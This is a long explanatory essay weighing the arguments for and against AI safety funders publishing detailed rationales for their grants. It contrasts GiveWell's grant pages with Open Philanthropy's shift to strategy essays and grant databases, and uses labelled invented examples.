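# Arguments for and against detailed public rationales for AI safety grants

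## What a public grant rationale is and who publishes one

A public grant rationale is a published explanation of why a funder made or refused a grant. AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and philanthropic funders pay for many of its independent researchers, think tanks and training programs. These funders differ widely in how much they explain. Some publish only the recipient and the amount. Grantmakers investigate applications and decide on or recommend grants, and a few funders have published a grantmaker's doubts about the person receiving the money.

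People who want fuller explanations claim that publication makes funders accountable and lets small donors, who cannot investigate every group themselves, rely on a larger funder's reasoning. They also expect outside readers to catch mistakes that staff missed. People who want less publication object that writing takes time grantmakers could spend assessing applications. They suspect that staff write less frankly about a project when its leader will read the page, and they worry that a published doubt or refusal can harm a grantee or declined applicant. They also worry about information hazards, the harm that true information can do once it spreads, for instance by helping a political opponent prepare for a campaign.

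### What a reader learns at each level of disclosure

In an invented example, Dana Ortiz, who left a software job last year, asks a funder for $90,000 to spend twelve months testing whether one AI model can catch another that plants errors in code on purpose. The funder agrees.

If the funder publishes nothing, outsiders hear of the grant only when Ortiz mentions it. Another donor may spend a week investigating her without knowing that someone already has.

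A database entry might read "Dana Ortiz, $90,000, March 2026, research on AI oversight." From entries like this, a reader can add up what the funder spends on this kind of work, see whether the same few people keep receiving money, and write to Ortiz. The entry doesn't include the funder's reasons for picking her. Real entries look much the same. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists a grant to Training for Good with a title ("Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship"), a date (January 2025), an amount ($461,069) and a focus area.

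A one-paragraph summary gives the reader the idea behind the project. For example, the funder might write that AI companies increasingly let models check each other's code, that nobody knows how well this works against deliberate sabotage, and that Ortiz will measure it. Founders Pledge, a group that runs funds and advises donors, published such a summary about a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition. Its staff explained that the same AI model can score differently on the same test because testers do not record their conditions, and that the money pays for a public dashboard of comparable results. The summary gives a clear reason for the grant but leaves out how the project might fail and what the funder nearly objected to.

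A full rationale also includes the funder's reservations. Ortiz's funder might report that two referees liked her pilot study but a third thought the planted errors were too easy to find. It might add that she has never run a year-long project alone, that the grantmaker gives her a 60% chance of finishing a paper by the following spring, and that the funder would have declined at $150,000. Readers can then dispute particular judgments and, in a year, check the forecast.

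Published rationales have some of these features but seldom all of them. In its March 2024 payout recommendations, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from pooled donations, noted that one student might have less relevant mentorship than comparable candidates. It then reported that he had won places in four of the six PhD programs he applied to and had graduated early enough that he would not need the whole grant. In Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, the writer admitted to being "not well placed to form an inside view" (a judgment from the technical details) on whether a research agenda would succeed, then listed what had made the grant attractive anyway.

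Now suppose the funder turns down Lee Park, who wanted $200,000 for similar tests, and publishes the reason, which is that his plan repeated experiments others had already run. This helps readers see where the funder draws the line between applications it accepts and those it rejects. Even very detailed accounts of successful applications do this poorly because they show only one side of that line. Park's next potential funder can also read the reason. AI safety funders' databases and grant lists record awards, so a reader who cannot find Park in them cannot tell whether he applied, was rejected, or received money privately.

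### Kinds of funder, and whom each must persuade

How much a funder explains depends a good deal on who could stop giving it money.

A single-donor funder gets its money from one household or a few. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest in AI safety and gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are partly best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million across 226 awards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is second on the list of single-donor funders with a public round, at about $35 million. It organizes grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Staff at these funders must persuade the donor, who can ask to see any analysis. The public has no such power, though Coefficient Giving now wants to work with more donors, each of whom may also ask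 for reasons.

A public fund pools gifts from many people and lets its managers choose the grants. The best-known example in AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. Its donors gave before they knew which projects would receive the money, so they were backing the managers' judgment. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, treated that as a reason to close it when he and his colleagues decided to step back this year. He argued in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the track record mostly reflected particular people, and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned.

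Public funds are also accountable to organizations that advise donors. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, its researchers had recommended the Long-Term Future Fund after evaluating it, but declined to extend that recommendation to the fund's successor. They plan to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when it will have grants to examine.

A regranting program gives individuals budgets to award on their own judgment, without having to persuade a committee. Manifund, founded in 2023, runs one, and the *Bulletin* counts 234 grants and about $6 million from its platform in 2025. Such a program still has to convince its donors that it chose its regrantors well. Manifund's public regranting page gives donors some basis for judging this by listing each regrantor's top grants by year.

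Government programs spend public money, so they answer to ministers and taxpayers. The UK's AI Security Institute runs one called the Alignment Project, which had £27 million to support about 60 projects as of February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Its backers also include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Because companies that build AI are helping to pay for research on whether AI is safe, the Institute must also satisfy researchers who wonder whether those companies influence which projects it funds. OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million, said its money would not affect selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Outsiders could check that assurance much better from published reasons for each award than from a list of winners.

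### What funders publish in late 2026

The most important recent change happened at the biggest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. From 2012 to mid-2025, it published a web page with a short summary for most grants. The November 2025 version of its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says it has replaced these pages with a database for each of its funds, covering the vast majority of grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, and one entry sometimes covers several similar grants. In rare cases, Coefficient Giving does not publish a grant because publicity could endanger a grantee, invade someone's privacy or make the work much less effective. The *Bulletin* took its 2025 count from those databases, so they were still in use in the middle of 2026. Its compiler could not work out how much AI safety money Coefficient Giving had given through unpublished grants.

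The loss was smaller than it sounds, because the old pages were brief and were written after the decision by people who had not investigated the grant. According to Open Philanthropy's 2025 description of its procedure, once a grant was approved, the communications team drafted text on what the grant was and why the organization had made it. The grant investigator then checked the draft and might send it to the grantee for corrections. Since 2023, most pages on grants to individuals had also left out the person's name.

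Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants...*, counted the paragraphs of main text in the write-up of the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas, which run from farm animal welfare to AI. He made the count on 17 February 2024 and left out standard lines such as the investigator's name. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, and their write-ups averaged 2.5 paragraphs. Of the 30 write-ups, 23 had a single paragraph, and the other seven averaged a little over seven paragraphs each.

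Counting paragraphs is a crude measure, since one dense paragraph can explain more than a padded page. Grilo's sample also covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, so it is weak evidence about AI safety grants in particular. But it consists of the largest grants in each area, which one might expect to be explained most fully. The contrast with GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of and that publishes its analyses at length, was deliberate. Open Philanthropy had announced in 2016 that it would explain less about individual grants.

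EA Funds also came to publish less detail. Its managers once explained their reasons in payout reports, which list a round of grants, but later relied mainly on a public database. Grilo found that the vast majority of database entries across its four funds were one sentence long, with a mean of 14.4 words. An EA Funds employee who goes by Linch objected in the comments that this ignored the payout reports, the latest of which ran to 13,000 words on 327 grantees. Grilo replied that only 15 of those grants had a few paragraphs and that the rest had a sentence each. Both were right, so a reader could study a small sample closely but learn almost nothing about the other 312 grants. By 2026, according to the *Bulletin*, the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time.

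In August 2026 EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund as the Long-Term Future Fund's replacement, with a full-time team and about $1 million to start. The new fund will keep the database. Its team also promises public reports, quarterly at first, with totals by cause area and grant size and write-ups explaining selected grants. Grants that need privacy will stay out of the database and count only in the totals, so readers can see how much goes unlisted. The team has asked donors to judge it by these reports, and the first should appear before the end of the year.

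Other funders vary in how much detail they publish, and larger grants do not reliably come with more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names most of the twelve evaluators in its 2025 round and breaks down each recommendation by panel, to the nearest thousand dollars, but gives no reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which one panel accounted for $1,561,000 and another for $46,000. The stated purpose is "General support." A reader can see that the panels probably disagreed sharply, but not what they disagreed about.

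In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), one of those evaluators, published his own findings on organizations he had assessed for the fund in 2024 and 2025, along with some that had not applied. He warned that he had too little time to investigate them all seriously, and offered to remove any organization that asked. The post gives his opinions, not the fund's rationale, but for many of these groups it is the closest thing to a rationale that a small donor can read.

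Manifund is one of the more open funders. Grilo found that it gave a few paragraphs of comment on its grants, several times as much as most other funders. Manifund also maintains *Trace*, a database that collects AI safety grants from public sources and therefore lacks any information the original funders leave out.

This summer Oliver Habryka, who formerly wrote detailed public evaluations for the Long-Term Future Fund, launched the newest entrant, a platform on which several funders can share applications and split the cost of grants. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) lists Tallinn, Moskovitz and the closing Long-Term Future Fund among the backers of a first round of $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators may write up their views on each applicant, and the platform encourages them to share these with all participating funders and evaluators. The widest audience they can choose is everyone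 on the platform except the applicants, so the write-ups are not public. Habryka expects to announce the first recommendations by 23 October 2026.

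## GiveWell's case for explaining every grant

GiveWell explains its grants more fully than any large AI safety funder. It looks for the health programs in poor countries that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and directs donors' money to them. GiveWell says it publishes the details of its process and reasoning "so that our audience can come to its own conclusions."

### What GiveWell publishes

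GiveWell staff expect to publish a page for every grant they recommend, according to *Our Approach to Transparency*, last updated in January 2024. They keep a list of all such pages since 2014. The pages cover small grants as well as large ones, including $13,580 to the University of Warwick to recruit policymakers from low-income countries for a program there and $41 million to the Against Malaria Foundation to support mosquito net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For almost five years, senior staff could also recommend small grants without spending much time on them, a practice GiveWell ended in February (GiveWell 2026). Some of those grants have pages too.

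Since 2023, GiveWell's grant pages have included a summary of what the grant does, the key assumptions, the estimated cost-effectiveness and the largest sources of uncertainty. Staff support statements of fact with links or footnotes, and GiveWell tells readers they can assume that no further support exists for a statement without one.

When GiveWell's staff lose interest in a type of program after a quick look, they publish a short note explaining why. In July 2025, for example, GiveWell explained why it was giving less priority to research on secondary school vouchers. These notes are much easier to publish than the refusal of Lee Park in the invented example above, because they don't put an applicant's reputation or future applications at risk.

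GiveWell gives every grantee a chance to review and respond to the reasoning behind its grant. When staff substantially revise a charity review or a report on a type of program, they leave the old version online. They also mark redactions in the records of Board meetings, and say so when they withhold a document entirely. GiveWell has run a contest for critiques of its work and keeps a public list of its major mistakes.

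Explaining every grant gets harder as the number of grants grows. GiveWell (2026) approved 131 grants to 69 organizations between February 2025 and January 2026, or about eleven a month. Its public email announcements list 38 new grant pages between 27 May and 1 December 2025, or about six a month. The comparison is rough, because one page can cover several grants and pages appear after approval, sometimes long after. GiveWell published its page on a $17.5 million grant from June 2023 two years later. According to GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, it expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, so the backlog may well grow.

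### One grant page from start to finish

In June 2025 GiveWell recommended $1.9 million for the Alliance for International Medical Action (ALIMA), a medical aid organization, to keep about 16 health facilities running for a year in two conflict-affected districts of northern Cameroon. The US government had cancelled ALIMA's earlier funding. GiveWell published its account of the decision, *ALIMA — Primary Healthcare and Malnutrition Treatment in Far North Cameroon (June 2025)* (2026), the following February, after ALIMA's staff had reviewed it.

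The page opens with the staff's conclusion that the program does 7 to 11 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash, GiveWell's usual benchmark. They also expect to learn how to assess broad health programs, having mostly evaluated narrower ones. Their main reservations come next: they investigated for four to six weeks instead of the usual two to three months, the estimate is close to the threshold for funding, and they are unsure how many patients would have found treatment without ALIMA.

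The details of the program and its budget come next. Half of the money pays health workers, 18% buys medical supplies, 8% covers transport and mobile clinics, and 24% goes to management, training and overhead.

GiveWell then shows how it reached its estimate. It expects ALIMA to treat 33,305 children under five. It assumes that about 3% of them would otherwise die and that treatment cuts that risk by 46%, which comes to 433 deaths averted. The same steps for older patients give 104 more. Staff value each death averted at 119 units for a young child and 73 for someone older, and add an allowance for the benefits to children's development. They then apply adjustments, including a 30% discount for patients who would have found care anyway and 20% for problems on the ground. They estimate that the grant is 8 times as cost-effective as cash. Staff also show how the estimate changes with each assumption.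 If the death rate without treatment were 1%, the grant would be 4 times as cost-effective as cash, and at 7% it would be 22 times.

GiveWell's threshold at the time was 10. Two cruder models gave about 9 and between 7 and 8, so all three central estimates were below it. Staff write that benefits they had not modeled, such as help with vaccine delivery and disease outbreaks, raised their best guess above the threshold. A skeptical reader can find this in a few minutes and see that the grant depends on those benefits. If the main model is right, they have to be worth about a quarter as much as the benefits it counts.

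The section on risks is just as specific. The grant would fall below the threshold if half the patients, instead of 30%, could find care elsewhere. Staff could not visit the facilities and relied heavily on ALIMA's own data. The page ends with staff forecasts. They gave a 50% chance that GiveWell would decide by January 2026 to renew the grant, and a 60% chance that by then it would recommend separate funding to monitor the work. The page went up after that deadline but doesn't report either outcome, and only links to GiveWell's internal forecasts. Staff also gave a 50% chance that ALIMA would treat more than 12,000 young children for malnutrition or malaria by June 2026.

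Even with this page, readers have to take some things on trust. Four of its eleven listed sources are unpublished: ALIMA's program data, its budget, GiveWell's analysis of the data, and a conversation with the director of a local hospital. An outsider can check the arithmetic and dispute the discounts, but cannot see the records behind the patient numbers.

An outsider can also compare the page with what staff say elsewhere. In a podcast that GiveWell (2025) recorded that December, program officer Rosie Bettle put the cost at about $40 per person treated, compared with about $6 for a malaria prevention program. The page gives $29, which matches $1.9 million divided by about 65,000 patients. Bettle may have been rounding from memory or using an earlier estimate. The difference matters a little because she named the high cost per person as a reason the decision had been difficult. Nobody could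 have noticed it if GiveWell had published only the amount and the recipient.

### Three reasons to go to the trouble

Holden Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, gave the fullest defense of the practice. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, later led Open Philanthropy.

He argued that writing improves the funder's own thinking, because drafting a public page makes staff work out what they believe, and discussing the draft with the grantee often corrects them on key points. He admitted that writing took a lot of time, but he classed much of it as "refining and checking our thinking." His account is plausible, though it comes from an insider. It also supports publication less directly than it seems to, since a private memo sent to the grantee for comment would bring many of the same corrections. Publication adds some pressure to get the memo right, and it reaches readers who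 know things that neither the funder nor the grantee does.

Of GiveWell's arguments, the one about trust depends most on publication. Karnofsky doubted that any reader checked most of GiveWell's claims. Instead, readers picked claims that seemed unlikely or conflicted with their beliefs, and followed the links until they understood the reasoning. Some did this a lot, some a little, and others relied on people who had done it.

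Readers can expose a funder's bad claims by checking only a small share of what it publishes. If a fraction *p* of the claims would fail a check, and readers make *n* checks at random, the chance that at least one check finds a bad claim is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a website has a thousand claims, 5% of them bad, and thirty readers check two each. They check at most 6% of the claims but have about a 95% chance of finding a bad one. The funder cannot know which claims they will pick, so the only safe policy is to get nearly every claim right.

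By the same formula, if only one claim in 200 is bad, sixty checks have about a 26% chance of finding any. So spot-checks can expose a careless organization but are unlikely to catch one wrong number. Readers also check claims that look odd rather than choosing at random, which helps them find implausible mistakes but not plausible ones. And a reader who finds an error has to report it, or everyone else will go on trusting the site.

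Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes a professional spot-check of GiveWell. Its researchers, who spent about 20 working days on each organization that year, examined one of GiveWell's top charities and two of its grant evaluations. They concluded that GiveWell's standards remained high, but wanted grant evaluations that were easier to follow and better justification for subjective inputs. One of the grant evaluations concerned the malnutrition charity Taimaka. GiveWell's *Taimaka* (2025) lists as its first reservation that staff are unsure how much malnutrition treatment reduces deaths. Donors who follow Giving What We Can's recommendations benefit from this check without reading GiveWell's pages themselves. The researchers also put questions to GiveWell directly, so they did not rely only on its published pages.

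Karnofsky's remaining argument is that public rationales help people who are new to giving. He thought they had far too little to learn from, because funders rarely explained themselves and intellectuals wrote about public policy instead of philanthropy. A published rationale shows them how a professional weighs a grant, including the doubts. Most of this benefit goes to people outside the organization, so a funder that counts only its own gains will publish too little.

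### The difficulties GiveWell accepted

The same essay also covers the drawbacks. When readers spot-check a careless page, they trust the careful ones less. But decisions about giving always involve guesswork, and a funder that published only what it could prove would leave out much of its reasoning. Karnofsky recalled a funder who kept its reasons private because they were not up to academic standards and would not look credible. GiveWell chose to publish its guesses and label them with phrases such as "we would guess that." It also began having staff members check most public pages they had not written before publication, to make sure that each statement had appropriate support.

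A harder problem is that GiveWell usually can't disclose information about its own work without disclosing information about somebody else. If it admits that a grant went badly, it also reveals that the grantee did badly. Karnofsky feared that good organizations would avoid a funder that exposed them to that risk. So staff sent prospective grantees examples of past write-ups, often tried to agree on a first write-up before the grant went ahead, and sometimes negotiated over wording for weeks or months. Organizations could also withdraw from a review. Staff were generally reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee highly uncomfortable, so the absence of a criticism doesn't prove that nobody made it.

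GiveWell's 2025 survey of organizations that had been through a grant investigation offers a little evidence on whether grantees mind public explanations. The 80 anonymous respondents gave an average satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5, with particularly high marks for honest and transparent communication. That is encouraging, but the survey would not have reached organizations that stayed away for fear of publicity. GiveWell also heard from only five of the 22 people it contacted about investigations that ended without a grant.

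The last difficulty was that hardly any other funders published their reasons for grants. Organizations were used to being asked for a budget, but a request to publish the funder's opinion of them surprised them, and senior people on both sides had to spend time explaining and reassuring. Karnofsky believed that publishing would take far less effort if it became even moderately common. If he was right, every funder that publishes makes it easier for the next one, and GiveWell was doing more than its share of the work.

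He still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, for reasons specific to GiveWell. Its influence depended on persuading strangers to follow its recommendations, and it hoped to change how other foundations behaved. He did not think every philanthropic organization should put in as much effort, and he promised to reconsider if GiveWell could do more good by caring less about transparency.

### How well the model fits AI safety

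GiveWell's case depends on outsiders being able to check much of the evidence for its grants, and on GiveWell's role as an adviser to the public. An AI safety funder may share one of these features, both or neither.

The more obvious problem is that AI safety funders lack comparable evidence. GiveWell makes many judgment calls, but it can use surveys to count deaths and compare a new health program with similar ones it has already studied. Other funders can then summarize its conclusions in a sentence. Coefficient Giving (2025), for instance, reported GiveWell's estimate that a $7.8 million grant for iron supplements in India would avert more than 500,000 cases of anemia a year. Nobody can count the AI disasters that did not happen, so nobody can give a similar estimate for Dana Ortiz's research on sabotaged code.

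But outsiders can partly check the results of some AI safety grants. A funder of a policy fellowship could publish the cost per fellow and a forecast of how many will hold relevant jobs in two years. A funder of a tool like the EvalEval dashboard could name the groups it expects to use the tool. When an established researcher applies, technical readers can dispute the funder's opinion of the applicant's published papers. Whether these results make the world safer remains a judgment, but readers can tell that judgment apart from the parts they can check.

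GiveWell's case applies less well to grants for people early in their careers, because much of the evidence consists of private references and a grantmaker's impression from an interview. It may apply least well to diplomacy. Longview Philanthropy, which recommends grants to donors, lists a $50,000 grant to the Pacific Forum to hold unofficial dialogues between the United States and China. Outsiders can confirm that a meeting took place, but they will find it very hard to learn whether it changed anyone's mind.

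GiveWell's ALIMA page suggests that weak evidence is not a good reason to publish nothing. In it, GiveWell staff described benefits they had not measured and acknowledged that these tipped the decision. An AI safety funder could do the same for a grant based almost entirely on judgment, and readers could still check whether the reasons are consistent with each other. But readers could not trace claims to their sources, and spot-checks that keep ending at "private conversation" do not build much trust.

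The largest funders don't meet the other condition, advising the public. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund answer mainly to their donors, so Karnofsky's argument about trust gives them little reason to publish, although writing might still sharpen their thinking. His argument about new donors applies especially strongly to them, even though they gain the least from publishing. They have looked at more AI safety projects than almost anyone, so newcomers would learn the most from their reasons.

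Public funds come closer, because they do have to persuade strangers. Longview also runs one of these, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $700 each. Longview presents it as a way to support good organizations without investigating them individually. Its 2024 report gave donors a summary of each project, an explanation of how the project was supposed to work, and the host organization's track record, along with updates on the previous year's grants. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, the fund sometimes relies on its own reading of other funders' evaluations. If those evaluations are unpublished, donors can't fully check the fund's reasoning.

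Advisers meet the condition most closely. Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can and Mowshowitz all tell other people where to give, as GiveWell does, and lose their influence if readers stop believing them. GiveWell's example is therefore most useful to an adviser or public fund that backs training programs, tools and research by people with a track record. It is much less useful to a single-donor funder paying for private diplomacy.

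## Open Philanthropy's case for explaining strategy, not each grant

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell with a plan to disclose nearly everything, and dropped the plan within about five years. Karnofsky wrote both the plan and, in 2016, the case for dropping it. That case partly contradicted his 2007 blog post, in which he called large foundations arrogant for keeping their reasoning confidential.

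### From full disclosure to a database

GiveWell started GiveWell Labs in 2011 to look for good grants in any field, with at least $1 million to spend. In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky promised to publish material from every stage of the search. Staff would list their sources of ideas and post notes from the most useful conversations. They would explain on the blog why they had dropped some ideas, list every proposal they considered, and release what they collected on the ones they investigated in depth. He expected confidentiality agreements to force some exceptions. Lee Park, the declined applicant in the invented example, would have been on the list of proposals, with notes from the staff's discussions of his plan.

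The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, partly to signal how much it disclosed, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). At the time, it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, in-depth write-ups of most grants, and candid accounts of the possible drawbacks of people it was hiring. It allowed shorter grant pages to save staff time or to spare a grantee who was uncomfortable with what the page would say, and it didn't want those pages to look very unusual. This was sensible, since every short page would otherwise have looked like a warning about the grantee, but it also meant readers couldn't tell why a page was short.

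In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer write at length about grants by default. Staff would still write in detail about many grants, especially those that best represented their thinking. For most others, they would publish the date, amount and recipient, with a link to a page about the focus area. He described the practical changes as relatively minor, but short entries became the norm over the following years. Grilo found that by February 2024 even the largest grants mostly had a single paragraph, and in mid-2025 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing the summary pages. Coefficient Giving's communications director explained that the "radical transparency" of the early years "didn't scale well."

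Karnofsky also came to prefer "openness" and "information sharing" to "transparency," which he thought implied that outsiders could follow the reasoning behind every decision. For Dana Ortiz's grant, a transparent funder would publish the referees' doubts and the 60% forecast, while an open funder might publish an essay on why it supports research into AI oversight and list her grant under that heading. The new terms described the policy more accurately but made it harder to enforce, because a funder can claim to be open at almost any level of detail. The old term has since returned in Coefficient Giving's page on how it publishes grants, which mentions a "commitment to transparency."

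### The 2016 argument

Karnofsky began by distinguishing GiveWell, which advises the public, from Open Philanthropy, whose job was to give money as well as possible and share what it learned. Open Philanthropy therefore had no general duty to explain a grant, and had to decide each time whether an explanation would do enough good to justify the effort.

He then argued that explanations had come to take more work. Open Philanthropy had hired specialists and come to rely on outside experts, including technical advisers on AI. Much of what staff believed now came from years of conversations that they could not easily reproduce for a stranger. He gave the example of two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI, which took him more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. GiveWell avoids this problem by looking for grants it can defend with public, verifiable information.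 Open Philanthropy had dropped that requirement so that it could consider riskier projects with larger possible benefits.

The same gap made explanations less useful. Readers can criticize only the outline they see, and staff have usually heard the obvious objections already. Suppose Ortiz's grantmaker backed her because four researchers, in separate conversations over two years, had complained that nobody was testing AI models against deliberate sabotage. If the public page reads only "experts consider this area neglected," a critic has almost nothing to work with. So Open Philanthropy took most of its criticism from people who already knew the field.

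This premise fits AI safety well, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation. In a few sentences, the grantmaker could say that she relied on four researchers, whether any of them works with Ortiz, and what would change her mind. Readers could then judge how much weight the conversations deserve.

Karnofsky also pointed to contested areas, where opponents can use a grantee's published plans and hostile readers can damage the funder's reputation. In 2017 he described these risks again and added that the material most likely to help readers overlapped little with the material that carried the biggest risks. If so, the risks justify keeping particular facts and grants private but give little reason to shorten the rest.

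Publishing also took more work because Open Philanthropy changed how it wrote up grants. Program officers, who run each grantmaking area, had once used a single document to recommend a grant internally and explain it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only the internal version, and other staff prepared the public one. This gave program officers more time for their main work, but it made the public page an extra task with no internal use. A smaller funder that still writes one document per grant avoids this extra work, though it may have to remove confidential passages.

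The argument depends most on Karnofsky's belief that the main benefit of openness was showing people how the funder thinks, so that they could decide whether its style of reasoning appealed to them and other philanthropists could learn from it. He thought a funder could provide essentially all of this benefit through essays, annual reviews, pages on each focus area and a selection of detailed write-ups.

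That is plausible for someone deciding whether to care about AI safety at all, but much less so for a donor choosing between two AI safety groups, or for an applicant like Park who wants to know what a successful plan looks like. They can learn from an essay on AI risk why the funder supports the field, but not why it chose Ortiz.

Karnofsky's argument also leaves out a middle option. He weighed explaining every decision nearly in full against explaining the strategy and a selection of grants, but did not consider writing three to five paragraphs about every large grant. In the discussion of Grilo's count, one commenter who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses praised them but warned against publishing them. He thought critics would find errors, and that removing those errors first would take more work than it was worth. Another replied that a funder could publish much more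 than a paragraph without publishing its internal analysis. He added that a mistake in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than one in a thirty-page analysis, because the summary contains mostly the facts that drove the decision. Short write-ups should therefore bring fewer trivial corrections, which addresses much of the first commenter's concern.

### Grants that are hard to defend in public

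Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Open Philanthropy set out the idea in an essay by Karnofsky in April 2016, five months before the change of policy. He compared two hypothetical $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths on average. He suspected that many of the best opportunities in practice resembled the second. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who, by one historian's account, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

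He worried that staff considering a grant would picture the public write-up and back away if the case looked too hard to make. Suppose a grantmaker scores Ortiz's project at 12 and a well-known university lab's at 10. If she dreads explaining why she picked an unknown former software engineer, and this lowers Ortiz's score by three points in her mind, the lab gets the money. Nobody outside would notice anything wrong, because the write-up of the lab's grant would read well. The loss could be large for a funder that expects a few grants to produce most of its results. Projects that are easy to explain to outsiders are also more likely to have other funders already.

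Karnofsky described this as a fear and gave no example of a grant that Open Philanthropy had lost this way. His example of a cause that was hard to explain was macroeconomic policy, which Open Philanthropy had worked on anyway. He had also pushed for separate public write-ups partly to prevent this problem, since other staff began them only after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas behind a grant. If it works, this separation should keep publication from distorting the choice much. But if grantmakers still worry because they know a page will appear, a database entry naming an unusual recipient might worry them too.

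Even in his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky asked for more explanation than most later grant pages could provide. He wanted readers to learn a decision's main pros and cons, its key premises, the process behind it, and what they could do to reach a confident view of their own. He did not expect the page to persuade them. On criminal justice, for example, staff told readers that the strategy rested on the views of one program officer, Chloe Cockburn, and explained why they had chosen her. An AI safety funder could meet this standard for most grants in about half a page.

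The essay acknowledges that some grants will have strong support from the staff's friends and little from anyone else, and that staff are then at greater risk of losing their objectivity. Open Philanthropy's safeguards were internal, such as telling decision-makers about relevant connections and asking colleagues without such ties for their views. In August 2017, it later stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organizations. Outsiders may reasonably accept that a grant rests on trust in certain people, but they no longer have the information they would most want about those people.

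Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes two early bets that turned out well after staff had written about them publicly. One was a grant to CaRLA, a small group that campaigned for more housing in California, whose public write-up included a slightly tongue-in-cheek footnote. The other was hiring Lewis Bollard to lead farm animal welfare grantmaking in 2015, when staff wrote publicly that he might be too inexperienced. Publication didn't stop either bet, but both are successes that Berger remembered, and nobody can list the odd projects that a grantmaker quietly avoided.

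The letter also shows why a hits-based funder has a particular reason to record its expectations. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS started with five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But a funder that expects most of its projects to fail can't be judged on a single success or failure. To tell whether its staff are good at finding programs like MATS or simply made enough grants to find one, outsiders would need to know what staff expected of many grants, including the disappointing ones, and essays about strategy don't include that information.

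### What outside readers had contributed

In 2017 Karnofsky said that although GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had been publishing their reasoning in detail for nearly a decade, he struggled to think of a case in which an unexpected person's public comment had raised an important new point and changed his mind. The valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with the staff. He acknowledged an unflattering explanation, that he had valued public debate when he was an outsider who needed information and lost interest once he could get it privately. He thought this was partly true but that other factors mattered more.

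Several readers suggested that those well-informed people had first found the organization through its public writing. Someone might read a grant page, follow the work for a year, write to the staff and become a valued critic, whom Karnofsky would by then no longer count as a member of the public. He accepted that this had sometimes happened, but he thought it called for publishing enough to interest such people, which is a much smaller task than explaining every decision.

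One critic compared eight posts from the GiveWell and Open Philanthropy blogs. Four were broad statements of principle or policy that he found vague, and they drew an average of four comments each. The other four made specific claims and drew an average of about 16. The post with the most comments, 27, was about Open Philanthropy's first grants to groups pressing companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The critic chose the posts himself, and another reader objected that flawed or controversial posts attract comments while solid ones often don't. The comparison is therefore thin evidence against the idea that a funder can get nearly all the benefits of openness by writing about strategy.

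The same critic objected that GiveWell had tried only one style of publishing, so its results were weak evidence about others. He gave the example of software projects that put their code online, where the public can follow every change without extra work by the programmers. Some get many corrections from strangers and others get none, so a few disappointing projects wouldn't show that publishing code is pointless. A funder could likewise announce its criteria in advance or release data for others to analyze. Karnofsky answered that he was describing his own experience, not making a general claim.

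That answer limits how far other funders can rely on his experience. It suggests that a long, finished analysis aimed at a general audience will seldom draw a new and important objection, but it is weaker evidence about a one-page note on Ortiz's experiment, which might reach thirty specialists who know whether her planted errors are realistic. Another reader pointed to the startup investor Y Combinator, which reads every application from strangers. An ordinary investment firm might get poor applications through its website because founders assume nobody reads them. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had published lists of questions and asked for help with them, but he still thought that people without a great deal of background would rarely raise something new.

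Other readers thought Karnofsky was focusing mostly on the benefits to the funder. Some said that Open Philanthropy's early reports on unfamiliar fields had saved them a lot of time, in one case months of research. One argued that as a funder gains expertise, it learns less from publishing while everyone else learns more. Karnofsky did count help to others as a benefit, and said he still preferred to publish when it seemed useful and the risks were small.

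### The argument now that other donors are involved

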